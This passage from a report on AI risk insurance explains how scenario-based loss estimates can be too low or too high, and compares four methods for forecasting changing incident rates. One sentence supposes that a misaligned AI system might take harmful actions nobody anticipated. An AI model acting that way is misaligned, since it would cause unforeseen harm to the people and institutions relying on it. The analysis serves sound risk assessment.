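Carpenter and colleagues compare this with the estimate of an analyst who does no organised speculation but still notices a share π of the imagined risk. That analyst's estimate is too low by

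(1 − π) × estimated frequency × estimated loss of imagined events

If π is zero, the analyst uses only observed events and misses the full $50 million. If π is 0.2, the shortfall is $40 million. Carpenter and colleagues also let π grow over time, since people may come to notice risks without a formal process, and under that assumption speculation has its greatest advantage at the start.

If underwriters overestimate imagined losses, their total can be less accurate than one based on the record alone. Suppose the imagined disaster really adds $50 million a year, but a vivid story leads the underwriters to estimate $200 million. Their total is then $150 million too high, while the total from the analyst who ignored the disaster is only $50 million too low. Ignoring imagined losses gives the smaller error whenever the underwriters' estimate is more than twice the true value. It is hard to estimate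 rare catastrophes accurately enough to stay below that threshold. In the epidemic forecasts described earlier, the middle half of the answers differed by up to a factor of 200.

Carpenter and colleagues worry that an exaggerated estimate could push the total past a "red line" at which a regulator would delay or prohibit AI. They consider this more likely in early rounds, when there are fewer other estimates to average it with. If one estimate is $1 billion a year and four others of the same risk are $50 million each, the average is $240 million; with 19 others, it is $97.5 million. Separating the writers from the underwriters should also help, because underwriters have no stake in a scenario and can assign it a very low frequency. But the supporting mathematics relies on the untested assumption that underwriters judge frequency more accurately as the imagined disaster grows.

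The estimator can also overstate expected loss when one kind of risk has several scenarios, because Carpenter and colleagues multiply the average frequency by the average loss, and large disasters are usually rarer than small ones. Suppose one scenario has a 10% annual frequency and a $1 billion loss, and another has a 0.1% frequency and a $100 billion loss. Each has an expected loss of $100 million a year, but multiplying the averages gives about $2.6 billion. This is another case of the covariance problem, and underwriters can avoid it by multiplying frequency and loss within each scenario before averaging.

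Publishing scenarios may also change the risk. Carpenter and colleagues note that attackers could learn from them, and that a misaligned AI system might choose actions nobody had imagined. They suggest keeping some scenarios private, although this would make it harder for outsiders to check the estimates.

### Four ways to estimate a changing rate

Insurers and forecasters can combine the following methods, which need different data and fail for different reasons.

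| Method | Data needed | Main ways it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Tie the rate to measured conditions | Incidents, use and conditions recorded together over time | The relation changes, or two conditions rise together and their effects look alike |
| Detect sudden changes | Frequent counts with consistent reporting and a measure of use | It reacts late, or mistakes a change in reporting for a change in risk |
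| Forecast over short periods | Recent incidents and repeated tests | Each period has too few incidents, especially severe ones |
| Give a range across scenarios | Consistent assumptions about capability, use and safeguards | The future falls outside the range, or users take the middle as a prediction |

Of these methods, only tying the rate to conditions estimates how much a given rise in capability would change the number of incidents. It is also the hardest to apply to AI, partly because AI incident records are short. Climate researchers have decades of weather and loss records from many places, while an AI forecaster may have three or four annual totals.

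Detecting a sudden change requires less theory but takes time. Suppose a company normally has one incident a month and the rate doubles. After four months it will have had about eight incidents instead of four. At the old rate, the chance of eight or more would be about 5%, so the company could not yet be confident that anything had changed. By then, at the recent pace, the length of tasks that agents can complete would have doubled again. With a lower threshold for raising an alarm, the company would detect the change sooner but have more false alarms. In the deepfake records, changing the analysis settings could also move the date of an apparent break by more than a year.

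Shorter forecasts reduce the error from using an old rate. If the incident rate doubles steadily over a year, a forecast for the year that uses the starting rate will be 31% too low. Updating the rate every three months cuts the shortfall to about 8%. But this improvement depends on knowing the current rate. If the expected number of incidents in a quarter is one, there is a 37% chance of seeing none, and an insurer that cut its price after each quarter without incidents would mostly be reacting to luck. Short policies can also leave customers without affordable cover just after a risk has grown.

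Scenario ranges are useful when nobody can defend a single forecast, but they can be wrong if their assumptions are wrong. Avanzi and colleagues mention that one widely used middle scenario projects about 1.5 degrees of global warming by 2030, a level the world had already reached by 2023. An insurer covering AI could make a similar mistake. Starting from 100 claims a year, it might assume that use will double or quadruple and that claims per use will stay level or halve, so its range would be 100 to 400 claims. If use quadrupled and a new model doubled the claims per use, the insurer would face 800 claims.
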